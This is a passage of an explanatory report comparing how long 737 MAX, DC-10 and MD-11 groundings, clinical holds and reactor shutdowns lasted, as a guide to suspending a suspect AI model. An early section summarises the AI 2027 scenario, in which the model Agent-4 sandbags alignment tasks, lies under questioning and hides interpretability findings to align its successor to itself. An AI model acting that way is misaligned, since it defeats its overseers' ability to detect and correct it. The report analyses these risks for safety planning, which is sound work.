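# How long safety groundings, clinical holds and reactor shutdowns lasted, and what they suggest about clearing a suspect AI model

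## What a safety hold is and how its length is measured

A safety hold stops the use of a product until someone has settled whether it is safe. A regulator can order the hold, or the owner can impose it voluntarily. Aircraft types, drug trials and nuclear reactors have all been put on hold, some for ten days and others for more than six years, and AI models were first put on hold in 2026.

The hardest AI holds to end are likely to be those over misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers did not intend. Suppose a developer finds evidence that its best model may be misaligned and stops using it. The evidence could be a false alarm, staff and customers want the model back, and rivals keep working in the meantime. Nobody has enough experience with AI models to say from the record how long the suspect model has to stay off, but aviation, medicine and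 nuclear power have decades of experience with safety holds.

### The decision in AI 2027

The best-known worked example of this decision is *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project is a small nonprofit group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which by September 2027 is running 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4. Agent-4 does most of the company's research and handles its cybersecurity.

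Two findings make the safety team suspicious of Agent-4. When an older model adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes, which are tools that read a model's internal activity, also keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover during work that gives no reason for them. But probes sometimes raise false alarms, and either finding alone could be explained as the usual odd behavior of AI systems.

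The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 until the team can finish more tests. Company leaders hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and the government sets up a committee of government and company representatives to oversee the company. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which research continues at almost full speed, with extra safety training and closer monitoring.

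The AI Futures Project's scenario has two endings from this point. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, after which the warning signs disappear but the model is still misaligned. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 used to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The answers contradict one another. From the lies, the team works out that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries about how to read a neural network's internals so that it could align the next model to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down permanently.

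The leak, the political uproar, the vote, the questioning and the shutdown all happen in October 2027, so the investigation lasts less than four weeks. OpenBrain also trains a replacement, Safer-1, that month. The first model that the AI Futures Project describes as aligned, Safer-2, exists by January 2028. In a footnote, the project estimates that rebuilding takes "a few months" off OpenBrain's lead.

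This is weaker evidence about clearing a model than it looks, because the investigators found the model guilty, and a handful of contradictions was enough to do that. If the frozen copies had all given the same account, the team would have had to decide whether they were honest or just well rehearsed, and the authors don't estimate how long that would take. They also assume that AIs do most of the intellectual work of the rebuilding, which they think would take hundreds of top human researchers many years. They do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, though they prefer it to continuing the race. A LessWrong post, *AI 202X*, quotes them as saying that the ending makes "optimistic" technical assumptions about alignment.

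The group recommends much longer periods than it forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the plan as including "a cautious decade spent solving alignment". The decade and the four weeks are not directly comparable, because solving alignment in general is a much bigger job than investigating one model. But the four weeks are a guess at what frightened people in a race would do, and the pressure could also be worse than in the original story. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors only one month behind.

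### Who can stop a product, and who can let it resume

In the United States, a fairly wide range of parties can stop an aircraft, a trial or a reactor, but few can end an official hold.

An airline can ground its own fleet at any time. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines did so and several others followed, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding*. A manufacturer can only recommend a grounding. Business Jet Traveler reported that Boeing advised suspending flights while saying it had "full confidence" in the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues binding US groundings, which ban flying an aircraft type, and in an emergency its head can issue an order with immediate effect. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), which grounded the MAX, keeps the ban in force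 until the FAA rescinds or modifies it. The ban covers US airlines and US airspace, and other countries make their own decisions.

The FAA more often issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying an aircraft type. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the agency issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. Many directives allow the aircraft to keep flying but require operators to inspect it or observe a limit.

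The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has both powers over drug trials. It can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a trial. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, may not proceed until the agency tells it the hold is over.

A reactor's owner may shut it down voluntarily, or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may order the shutdown. If a reactor exceeds one of its safety limits, the federal rules in the eCFR require a shutdown, and the owner may not resume operation until the NRC authorizes it. Even after a voluntary shutdown, the owner may need the NRC's approval to restart. Under the NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 0350* (2023), which covers plants shut down over serious performance problems or events, the NRC can list the actions it requires before it will approve a restart. The head of the NRC's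 regional office gives the approval, with the agreement of senior officials at headquarters. If the commissioners ordered the shutdown, they may have to approve the restart too.

It takes much less evidence to stop something than to release it. The FAA grounded the MAX on "the possibility of a shared cause" between two crashes. The NRC must meet a somewhat higher standard. If an owner challenges an order that takes effect immediately, the agency's staff must show that it rests on adequate evidence rather than "mere suspicion", in the rule's wording as reproduced by FindLaw. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team had a pattern of anomalies and a plausible explanation for them, arguably about as much evidence as the FAA had when it grounded the MAX. But there was no outside body with the power to act on it. Company executives sit on the committee that decides whether to stop Agent-4, and they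 would presumably also have helped decide whether to bring the model back.

### Five steps

A hold can involve five pieces of work:

1. Deciding to stop. Someone with the authority judges that the evidence is bad enough.
2. Finding the cause. Investigators look for the root cause, the underlying fault that started the chain of events, as distinct from the failure people saw.
3. Designing a remedy, such as a new part, new software, a warning or a change of management.
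4. Testing the remedy.
5. Getting it accepted by whoever has the power to end the hold, and often by other regulators, pilots, doctors or the public as well.

The steps in a hold usually overlap. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), an expert panel was reviewing proposed changes to the aircraft's flight-control software in the spring of 2019, while investigators were still working on both crashes. Tests of how the revised software coped with failures ran from 2019 until August 2020. Public comment on the design changes closed that September, and Boeing submitted its final design documents in October. When the FAA lifted the grounding in November, Ethiopia's investigation of the second crash was still open. Adding up the time each step took would therefore give a total longer than the hold itself. It makes more sense to identify which step was delaying the end of the hold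 at each point.

Some holds end before the cause is known. Boeing's 787s went back into service in 2013 with a battery installation redesigned to contain a fire, before investigators had established why the batteries had failed. This can be reasonable if the remedy covers every plausible cause and engineers can test it directly, for example by starting a fire inside a steel box and checking whether it gets out. The chief executive's compromise in *AI 2027* also leaves the cause unexplained, but OpenBrain has no comparable direct test. It judges its fixes by whether the alarms stop, and they would also stop if the model had learned to hide better.

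The release condition is what the people in charge require before they lift a hold. It may be an identified root cause, a passed test, a repaired part or a long list of all of these. The NRC's panels write theirs as a restart checklist. A vague release condition would plausibly prolong a hold, because the owner cannot tell when it has done enough.

### Counting the days

Hold length here means the number of days from the stopping order to official permission to resume. If the owner stopped voluntarily, the count starts on the day it stopped. The U.S. hold on the MAX lasted 616 days, from March 13, 2019 to November 18, 2020. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported that regulators in dozens of other countries had acted before the FAA did, so a count for Europe or Canada would begin earlier.

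The day the responsible authority gives permission to return to use is a better end point than the first day back in use, because it shows when the authority was satisfied. The actual return can come considerably later. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), airlines still had to fix existing aircraft, retrain pilots and carry out maintenance before flying passengers, and the time this took varied by airline. Where the return came noticeably later than the permission, its date should be recorded separately.

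Hold length is still a crude estimate of how long it takes to understand a fault. It is usually too high because it includes weeks when nobody was investigating, such as when documents were out for public comment or an airline had no urgent need of the aircraft. Occasionally it is too low, as with the 787, because investigators understood the fault only after the aircraft was released.

Holds also differ in how they end. A product may return unchanged, because the suspicion was wrong or the authority decided that the risk was acceptable. It may return with changes or conditions, as the MAX did, or it may not return at all. Agent-4 did not return, since OpenBrain built Safer-1 from an earlier model's basic training instead of repairing Agent-4. A real developer could easily produce a case that is harder to classify by lightly retraining the suspect model and releasing it under a new name.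 Aviation has a rule for a similar situation. An airworthiness directive still applies to an aircraft after its owner has modified the part in question, until the owner meets the directive or the FAA approves another way of dealing with the danger.

An outcome of "no return" can also turn out to be temporary. The NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 2562* (2024) sets out an inspection programme for restarting reactors whose owners had permanently closed them.

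### Two traps in the record

People who study how long past holds lasted tend to collect the famous ones, which are longer than ordinary ones. When the FAA grounded the MAX, it had not grounded a new aircraft type for six years, though it had kept issuing airworthiness directives throughout. The NRC expects its normal oversight to be enough for most troubled plants. Its managers consider how much the owner still has to discover about a shut-down plant's problems, and how long the shutdown is likely to last, when they decide whether to move the plant into the special process of Chapter 0350. A list of plants that went through that process is therefore partly a list of plants that managers expected to stay shut for a long time.

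The list is badly skewed as a guide to the typical safety problem. But a model that may be deceiving its developers, for reasons nobody understands, is not a typical problem, and it may be fairer to compare it with the cases where the most was left to discover.

The opposite error is to make holds look too short by counting only completed ones, which leaves out the products that never came back. Say the FDA stops ten drug trials on the same day. Seven resume, after 30, 60, 90, 120, 200, 400 and 700 days, and three never do. The median of the seven completed holds is 120 days, but only four of the ten trials had resumed by then. A company relying on that median would wrongly conclude that it had an even chance of resuming within four months. It took 200 days for half of the ten trials to resume, and the other half took at least 400 days or never resumed.

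Statisticians call this problem censoring, and they usually handle it by keeping the unfinished cases in the count and asking what share of all holds had ended by a given day. The records needed for this are often missing, because products that fail tend to disappear without an announcement. If every trial under a drug application stays on hold for a year or more, the FDA may move the application to inactive status. No permission to resume follows, so the hold has no length to record and would be missing from a table of hold lengths, as would Agent-4.

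## The Boeing 737 MAX, grounded for 20 months

Famous cases like the Boeing 737 MAX make holds look longer than they usually are. Its grounding was the longest of any jetliner in U.S. history, according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020). But the FAA, both houses of Congress and the Transportation Department's inspector general all published accounts of it, so we can work out fairly closely what was keeping the aircraft on the ground at each point. The FAA and Boeing had a good idea of what had gone wrong four months before the grounding began, so ignorance of the cause was not the main reason the aircraft stayed grounded.

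The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, and airlines started flying it in May 2017. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing another 157, for a total of 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020, after 616 days.

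### How one bad sensor brought down two aircraft

The MAX's engines are larger than those of the previous 737 and sit higher and farther forward. When the nose is very high and the aircraft is close to a stall (a sudden loss of lift), the engines make the pilot's control column feel lighter than federal rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose comes down and the column feels heavier. Airliners rarely fly in the conditions that call for it.

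In both crashes MCAS acted when it shouldn't have. The FAA (2020) explained the sequence in a summary that it published on the day it lifted the grounding:

1. A sensor gave a reading that was much too high for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor and nobody had noticed.
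2. MCAS responded as if the aircraft were about to stall. It moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees, so a full movement took about nine seconds.
3. The pilots pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which move the stabilizer back. When they let go of the switches, MCAS reset.
4. Five seconds later, with the sensor still giving the false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again.
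5. Each push started from wherever the stabilizer happened to be. Unless the pilots had completely undone the previous push, the movements added up, until pulling back on the column could no longer hold the nose up.

The pilots could have stopped this with a pair of cutout switches on the center console. But Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, because, Levin reported, the company had concluded that they could easily disable it with a decades-old emergency procedure. The bad sensor also set off several alarms at once, including a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall. A warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had chosen an optional gauge.

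### Four months with a directive instead of a grounding

Indonesian investigators recovered the Lion Air flight recorder and shared a preliminary analysis with the FAA on November 4, 2018, six days after the crash. The FAA and Boeing concluded that the stabilizer's movements were consistent with repeated activation of MCAS. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that let the MAX keep flying but required crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabilizer started moving by itself.

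The FAA thought this would be enough because a different crew had handled the same fault on the same aircraft one flight before the crash. That crew used the cutout switches and continued to their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no warning could handle the fault too. Two flights were little evidence for that conclusion, especially since the crew on the second flight had failed and everyone on board had died.

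The agency also told Boeing to fix the software. A review by the inspector general found that the FAA's certification engineers first examined MCAS in detail at this point, and that some of them had never fully understood how it worked (Insurance Journal, 2020). Boeing aimed to finish the redesign by April 12, 2019.

In December 2018 an FAA analysis warned of "as many as 15 future fatal crashes" over the life of the fleet, Aerospace America reported. Steve Dickson, who later headed the FAA, defended the decision not to ground the aircraft then, saying the agency believed its directive was sufficient. Fifteen crashes over several decades is about one every few years, and a fix was due in the spring, so the risk of waiting may have looked tolerable. The second crash came a month before Boeing's target date for the fix.

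The FAA waited three days after the Ethiopian crash to ground the aircraft. It received satellite tracking data from the flight on March 11 and analyzed it until the early hours of March 13. The same day, evidence from the crash site indicated that the aircraft had been in a configuration in which MCAS could operate. Together with the Lion Air recorder data, this suggested a common cause, and the FAA issued the grounding order.

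Some engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended a grounding before the agency ordered one, because the accidents looked alike, according to a later inspector general's review reported by NBC San Diego. One preliminarily estimated that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow, which an FAA official translated as a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. Because detailed flight data was lacking, the engineer never finished writing up the estimate and managers never reviewed it. According to CNN (2023), the inspector general found that waiting for data was normal FAA practice but called the agency's processes "outdated".

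The late start also makes the hold look shorter in a table. If the FAA had made the much better decision to ground the MAX on November 7, 2018, instead of issuing the directive, and had lifted the grounding when it actually did in 2020, the hold would have been 126 days longer.

### The repair that kept growing

Boeing had an early version of the new software almost as soon as the grounding began. In March 2019 the FAA board that sets pilot training requirements tried it in simulators and provisionally decided that pilots would need classroom instruction on MCAS but no extra flight training.

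The final version of MCAS compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on. This check is designed to catch the kind of miscalibration that the Lion Air aircraft had. If both sensors show that the nose is too high, MCAS can push it down only once, and can't do so again until the angle has fallen. MCAS is also limited in how far it can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can always keep the aircraft level with the column alone.

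That work alone does not seem enough to account for 20 months. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argued that MCAS itself needed only "the correct reset criteria" to be safe, and that the list of required changes grew as investigators examined how Boeing and the FAA had missed the danger.

The most important discovery came from certification tests in Boeing's engineering simulator. Testers found that if a processor or memory chip in a flight-control computer failed, the computer could send false commands to the stabilizer, much as MCAS had done, but without any faulty sensor. The FAA considered such a failure extremely remote, but if it happened, the aircraft would be safe only if the pilots reacted in time. After two crashes, the FAA was no longer willing to rely on that.

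Boeing responded by making the aircraft's two flight computers check each other continuously. If one computer's stabilizer commands differ from what the other calculates for a total of one second, the second computer takes over. This was a much bigger job than changing MCAS because it altered how the computers worked together. On a development flight, a warning light came on because the two computers were receiving slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software again. The MAX is also no longer allowed to take off with only one working flight computer. Testers must have found the original fault between March and November 2019, because Boeing had finished the first round of tests on the new arrangement by November.

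When the FAA reviewed the whole stabilizer system again, it also found that some of the wires controlling the stabilizer ran too close together. A short circuit could conceivably have moved the stabilizer without a command. The rule on wire separation dates from 2007 and applies to the MAX but not to earlier 737s. Boeing had to reroute wires in 12 places, which, unlike a software update, required physical work on every aircraft. Inspectors also found rags and tools left inside many of the parked jets, according to Levin, so the FAA ordered searches for debris.

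Not all of this was clearly necessary. The wiring had nothing to do with either crash, and the older 737s, which are exempt from the rule, kept flying. The FAA's position was simply that a design change has to comply with the regulations. The case for the new computer arrangement is much stronger. A chip failure could have had the same effect as MCAS, and the defense against it was the same quick pilot response that had already failed twice. If the FAA had approved Boeing's first version in April 2019, the MAX would have returned to service with that weakness.

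### Where the 616 days went

The FAA's timeline and its longer summary supply most of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 4–7, 2018 | Flight data point to MCAS, and the FAA issues its emergency directive |
| March 2019 | An FAA board tries an early version of the new software |
| March 13, 2019 | The FAA grounds the MAX |
| April 12, 2019 | Boeing's original target for the redesign |
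| November 2019 | The first round of failure tests on the two-computer software ends |
| Week of December 2, 2019 | Crews from four airlines take part in workload tests |
| Week of June 15, 2020 | The FAA makes its first audit of how Boeing developed the software |
| Week of June 29, 2020 | The FAA and Boeing make the certification flights |
| August 13, 2020 | The last failure tests end |
| September 14, 2020 | The FAA finishes its final software audit |
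| September 22, 2020 | Four regulators finish their joint review of pilot training |
| October 16, 2020 | Boeing submits its final design documents |
| November 17–18, 2020 | The FAA approves the design and lifts the grounding |

The well-publicized certification flights took about a week. Training took longer and was one of the last issues to be settled. The FAA's provisional decision on training, made in March 2019, applied only to the early software, which had changed several times by 2020. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union therefore tested Boeing's proposed training with a varied group of airline pilots near London's Gatwick Airport. They concluded that every MAX pilot needed a simulator session, although avoiding such sessions had been one of the plane's main selling points. The FAA then took public comments on the draft training requirements until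 November 2.

The pandemic's effect is harder to estimate, but it probably added three months at most and may have added a few weeks. The FAA's timeline has no dated certification milestone between the workload tests of December 2019 and the software audit of June 2020, and Covid-19 disrupted travel and work for the second half of that gap. But the timeline doesn't attribute any delay to the pandemic, and Boeing still had plenty of work to do on the software and wiring. The collapse in air travel also removed much of the commercial pressure to finish, and by the time the MAX was ready, airlines that had been desperate for it were trying to postpone deliveries.

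This rough breakdown assigns each of the 616 days to the step that was holding up the release at the time. Deciding to stop took none of them, and finding the cause of the crashes took almost none because the FAA and Boeing already suspected MCAS. Designing the remedy took about 262 days, if it ended with the first tests of the two-computer software in late November 2019. Testing took another 257 days, ending with the last failure tests in August 2020. The remaining 97 days went mostly to acceptance (public comments, the training review and the final paperwork).

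The split between design and testing is the least certain part of this breakdown. Boeing's engineers repeatedly returned to the design after tests, and auditors were still checking the software in September. The discovery of the computer fault could also count as part of finding the cause, although the fault hadn't caused either crash. However the days are divided, design and testing together took about 17 of the 20 months.

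Boeing's original target, April 12, was 30 days after the grounding. If reviewers had found no other faults and acceptance had still taken about three months, the hold might have lasted four to six months. By that estimate, the pandemic and the faults found during the review together added more than a year. Investigators of the Lion Air crash identified the likely cause in about one week, even faster than OpenBrain's investigators in *AI 2027*, but that speed was a poor guide to how long the aircraft would stay grounded.

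### The work and who did it

*Massive effort to re-certify 737 MAX* (Thomas, 2020) reports that the work took 391,000 hours of engineering and software development, 1,847 hours in simulators and 3,000 hours of flying. At 2,000 hours a year, the engineering and software work alone would take one person almost 200 years. The FAA reported that more than 40 of its own engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review. The FAA said its review lasted more than 22 months, so it began before the 20-month grounding.

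Boeing did nearly all the testing. The FAA analyzed more than 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator tests and ran about 50 hours of its own. This is normal in aviation, where the manufacturer has to show that its design complies with the rules and the regulator checks the evidence. The FAA usually lets Boeing employees approve some of the work on its behalf, but for the MAX changes it made every compliance decision itself.

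The FAA also commissioned a Technical Advisory Board, with members from NASA, the Air Force, a Transportation Department research center and the FAA itself. None of them had worked on the original certification. The board listed 11 things that had to happen before the MAX could return, including a fix for the computer fault, and the FAA addressed all of them before it lifted the grounding. The list was a fairly clear release condition, but the board wrote it during the review. It could not have been written when the grounding began in March 2019, because some of the faults on it had not yet been discovered.

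The FAA also asked Boeing for a single document analyzing how the whole stabilizer trim system could fail. HSToday, summarizing the inspector general's 2023 report, attributed the request to the number of complex issues that the safety reviews had raised. Without such a document, FAA engineers would have had to trace each possible failure through several documents. Boeing delivered the final version on August 25, 2020. A similar document would probably have exposed the danger of MCAS if the FAA had asked for one during the original certification.

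### Why other countries took longer

China was the first country to ground the MAX and one of the last to let it fly again. Brazil approved the aircraft within days of the FAA. Canada and the European Union followed in January 2021, about 22 months after grounding it. China's regulator approved it in December 2021, after nearly 33 months, and Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on it again until January 2023. Regulators therefore held the same aircraft, with the same faults and much the same repairs, for periods that differed by up to about a year.

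According to the FAA, the foreign regulators all reviewed identical data from Boeing. They disagreed about what to do with it. The best-documented disagreement was over the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

A faulty sensor can falsely set off the stick shaker, which may keep going while the pilots deal with the fault. Some foreign authorities wanted to let pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA tried this in 42 simulator tests. The pilots could pull the breaker, but not while staying properly strapped in and focused on flying. One had to leave his seat and took a long time to find the breaker. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker stopped the shaking but created new hazards that the crew didn't notice. The FAA decided that the noise was less dangerous than trying to stop it and left the step out of its checklist, but Canada and Europe allowed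 their own pilots to do it.

Neither side was obviously careless. The FAA has to approve a design for airlines all over the world, while other regulators need to consider only their own pilots and training. Europe and Canada also insisted on further improvements, but they let Boeing work on these after the MAX had returned, which kept their holds from lasting even longer.

The technical record alone doesn't explain why China took another 12 months to clear the MAX. When the FAA lifted its ban, China had given no clear timetable for the aircraft's return. Chinese experts had sat on an international panel that reviewed how the FAA originally certified the MAX, but China wasn't one of the four authorities that jointly evaluated the pilot training, so it may have had more checking left to do. Poor relations with Washington may also have contributed.

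### Objections to the release

Relatives of people who died on the Ethiopian flight opposed the FAA's decision. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law, told reporters that the agency's "aggressive secrecy" made it impossible to believe that the MAX was safe. FlightGlobal reported that the families had repeatedly asked for the technical descriptions of the fixes, the test methods and results, and the safety assessments. The FAA wouldn't release them, and Boeing wouldn't agree to their release.

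Dickson replied that he was "100% comfortable" with his own family flying on the MAX. He had taken the new training and flown the aircraft for two hours in September. The FAA also published its summary of the review, which is about 100 pages long and quite detailed about the software. Outsiders can see from it what the FAA concluded and why, but they can't use it to check the tests, which the families had asked to do.

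A month later the Senate Commerce Committee published a more specific complaint. Its investigators, who had talked to whistleblowers, found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. These tests were part of the recertification, so the committee was accusing Boeing of interfering with the evidence for releasing its own aircraft. Boeing said it took the findings seriously and was still reviewing the report, according to AIN's *Senate Report Blasts FAA and Boeing over Max Recertification* (2020).

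If the committee was right, the reaction times from those tests are weak evidence. That probably does only limited damage to the case for release, because the redesign was meant to make the aircraft safe even when pilots are slow. But it's worrying that this happened in what must have been one of the most closely watched reviews in aviation history.

Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the original certification followed the rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, argued that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice in less than five months, something was wrong with the rules. The FAA's eventual decision to release the MAX was also, formally, a finding that it complied. The better reason to trust the second finding is that far more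 people had looked for faults, and had found some unrelated to the crashes.

When the grounding ended, The Conversation similarly judged that the engineering was probably sound after such intense scrutiny, but that the safety culture at Boeing and the FAA would be slower to change and harder to measure.

### Getting the aircraft, and then the trust, back

By Thomas' figures, each parked jet needed about 900 hours of work before it could fly again, including 300 to bring it out of storage and 200 on the wiring. Airlines already owned 387 of the jets, and Boeing had built but not delivered another 450. American Airlines scheduled its first passenger flights for December 29, 2020, 41 days after the release. Southwest wanted to retrain all its pilots first and didn't expect to fly the MAX until well into 2021.

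One restriction on Boeing lasted much longer than the grounding. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing employees had issued these certificates on the FAA's behalf. The FAA took over this job for the MAX in 2019 and kept it after lifting the grounding, so its inspectors had to check each new aircraft in person.

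In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing's staff make the final checks and issue the certificates every other week, alternating with government inspectors. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reported that the two groups were reaching similar findings. On July 17, 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could certify all its MAX jets itself from the following week. The FAA had taken 20 months to clear the aircraft, and it took another five years and eight months to hand the final checks back to Boeing. During that second period, in a separate incident in January 2024, a panel blew off a MAX 9 in flight.

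## Two groundings after an engine tore off: the DC-10 in 1979 and the MD-11 in 2025

A DC-10 taking off from Chicago in May 1979 and an MD-11 taking off from Louisville in November 2025 each lost the left engine along with its pylon, the structure that joins the engine to the wing. Both three-engined jets crashed within a minute, killing everyone on board and some people on the ground. McDonnell Douglas had developed the MD-11 from the DC-10. The FAA grounded each type within two weeks of its crash, but it released the DC-10 after 37 days and the MD-11 after about six months. The MD-11's grounding was about five times as long even though the visible failure was nearly the same, but it was still less than a third as long as the 737 MAX's.

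### The forklift

American Airlines Flight 191 took off from Chicago's O'Hare airport for Los Angeles on May 25, 1979. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes but cannot ground or release aircraft, reconstructed the flight in its *Report on the 1979 Chicago Crash* (1979). A jet can normally keep climbing after losing one engine. But when the left engine came off with its pylon, the structure that attached it to the wing, the pylon tore open hydraulic lines. Only the fluid in those lines held out the slats, the panels on the front of the wing that add lift at low speed. The left wing's outer slats slid back in, which raised that wing's stall speed to 159 knots.

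The pilots could not see the wing from the cockpit, and the loss of the engine had cut power to the stall warning. They followed the standard engine-failure procedure, which required slowing down. At 159 knots the aircraft began to roll left, and it hit the ground beside a trailer park. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

The damage occurred about eight weeks earlier, when mechanics removed the pylon to replace its spherical bearings, the ball joints that attach it to the wing. McDonnell Douglas recommended removing the engine first, which left only the 1,865-pound pylon to lower. American and Continental Airlines thought it more efficient to lower the engine and pylon together on a forklift, a load of 13,477 pounds. The clearances were so small that a slight mistake by the forklift operator, or a slow leak in the forklift's hydraulics, could push the pylon against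 its fitting on the wing and crack the pylon's rear bulkhead. American was not required to get approval for the procedure and did not seek it.

Inspectors found similar cracks on four other American Airlines aircraft and two of Continental's, and mechanics had serviced all six in the same way. Continental had damaged the part twice before the crash, noticed, and repaired it. The NTSB said that one contributing cause was the failure of the airlines, the manufacturer and the FAA to share information about such incidents.

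### Twelve days of half measures

The FAA at first opposed a full grounding, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*. After inspections found cracked pylons on other aircraft, the agency grounded only the DC-10s that mechanics had serviced with a forklift. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reported that these partial measures gave the agency's critics an opportunity to challenge it. The Airline Passengers Association, a Texas company that sold flight insurance, asked a federal court in Washington to make the FAA ground every DC-10. One judge deferred to the FAA, but another, Aubrey Robinson, ordered the grounding.

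On June 6, twelve days after the crash, FAA head Langhorne Bond suspended the DC-10's type certificate, the design approval every DC-10 needed to fly. The FAA wrote in the order that the engine and pylon assembly "may not be of proper design". Time reported that McDonnell Douglas called the decision "extreme and unwarranted" because the defects had shown up only on the shorter-range version. The agency also closed American airspace to all DC-10s, including foreign ones, under *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40*. The grounding stopped 138 aircraft in the United States and 132 elsewhere, and Time put the airlines' losses at $5 million a day.

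In hindsight, the partial grounding looks more reasonable than its critics allowed. The forklift procedure did crack the pylons, and a DC-10 that had never gone through it was probably in little danger of losing an engine this way. But investigators were still unsure of the precise cause in early June, so the FAA would have been relying on an unconfirmed theory to let the other aircraft fly.

The suspension had no end date. The Press' *DC10 pylons 'the same'* (1979) reported that Bond, questioned by a congressional subcommittee a week later, could not say when the aircraft would fly again. By July 10 one airline had lost $7.5 million and was searching the world for spare jets, many of which were flying pilgrims to Mecca, according to The Press' *DC 10 ban may be lifted today* (1979).

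The FAA lifted the suspension on July 13. Because it had questioned the design, it in effect had to resolve that question first. By most accounts the agency was satisfied that maintenance had been mainly at fault, and it amended the certificate so that removing an engine and pylon as one unit made a DC-10 unfit to fly.

### Hidden wear in the MD-11

UPS Flight 2976, a freighter bound for Honolulu, took off from Louisville on November 4, 2025. It rose about 30 feet before hitting the roof of a UPS warehouse and crashing into industrial buildings, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The three pilots and 11 people on the ground died, and a 15th person died of injuries 51 days later.

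The authorities moved faster in 2025 than in 1979. On November 7 Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, advised airlines to stop flying the MD-11, and UPS did so. The next day the FAA grounded 109 American aircraft with an emergency airworthiness directive, later published as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025). On November 14 the FAA extended the ban to the remaining DC-10s and to the MD-10 because their pylons were similar, bringing the total to 167. The agency took both steps while describing the cause as still under investigation.

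Investigators fairly soon had strong reason to suspect fatigue at the back of the pylon, where two metal lugs hold a single spherical bearing. Both lugs had broken, and both contained fatigue cracks, which grow gradually under repeated loads. In January 2026 the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* added that the bearing's outer ring had cracked all the way around and split in two. Fatigue accounted for about 75% of the broken surface, so most of the damage had built up before the final break.

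Boeing had known that these rings could break. In a 2011 letter, it told airlines about four failures on three aircraft and said they posed no danger to flight. It recommended a new bearing without the groove where the cracks started, but only for aircraft that needed a replacement anyway, and airlines could still install the old type. At an NTSB hearing in May 2026, investigators counted ten failures over two decades, of which the FAA had heard about four, according to WAVE/WKYT's *UPS Flight 2976 'flew perfect' on morning of crash* (2026). Lugs had also fractured, as early as 2002. FAA officials testified that they had not known about the lug fractures and might otherwise have judged the danger differently.

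*UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reported that Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to extend the interval for thorough inspections from 19,900 cycles (a cycle is one take-off and landing) to 29,260. Boeing requested the change after seven reports of flawed bearings. The aircraft that crashed had flown 21,043 cycles, so UPS would have had to inspect it thoroughly under the old schedule but not the new one. UPS argued that it had relied on Boeing's assurance that the problem didn't threaten safety. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for the NTSB and the FAA, told Funk that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company had all played some role.

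### Six months for an approved method

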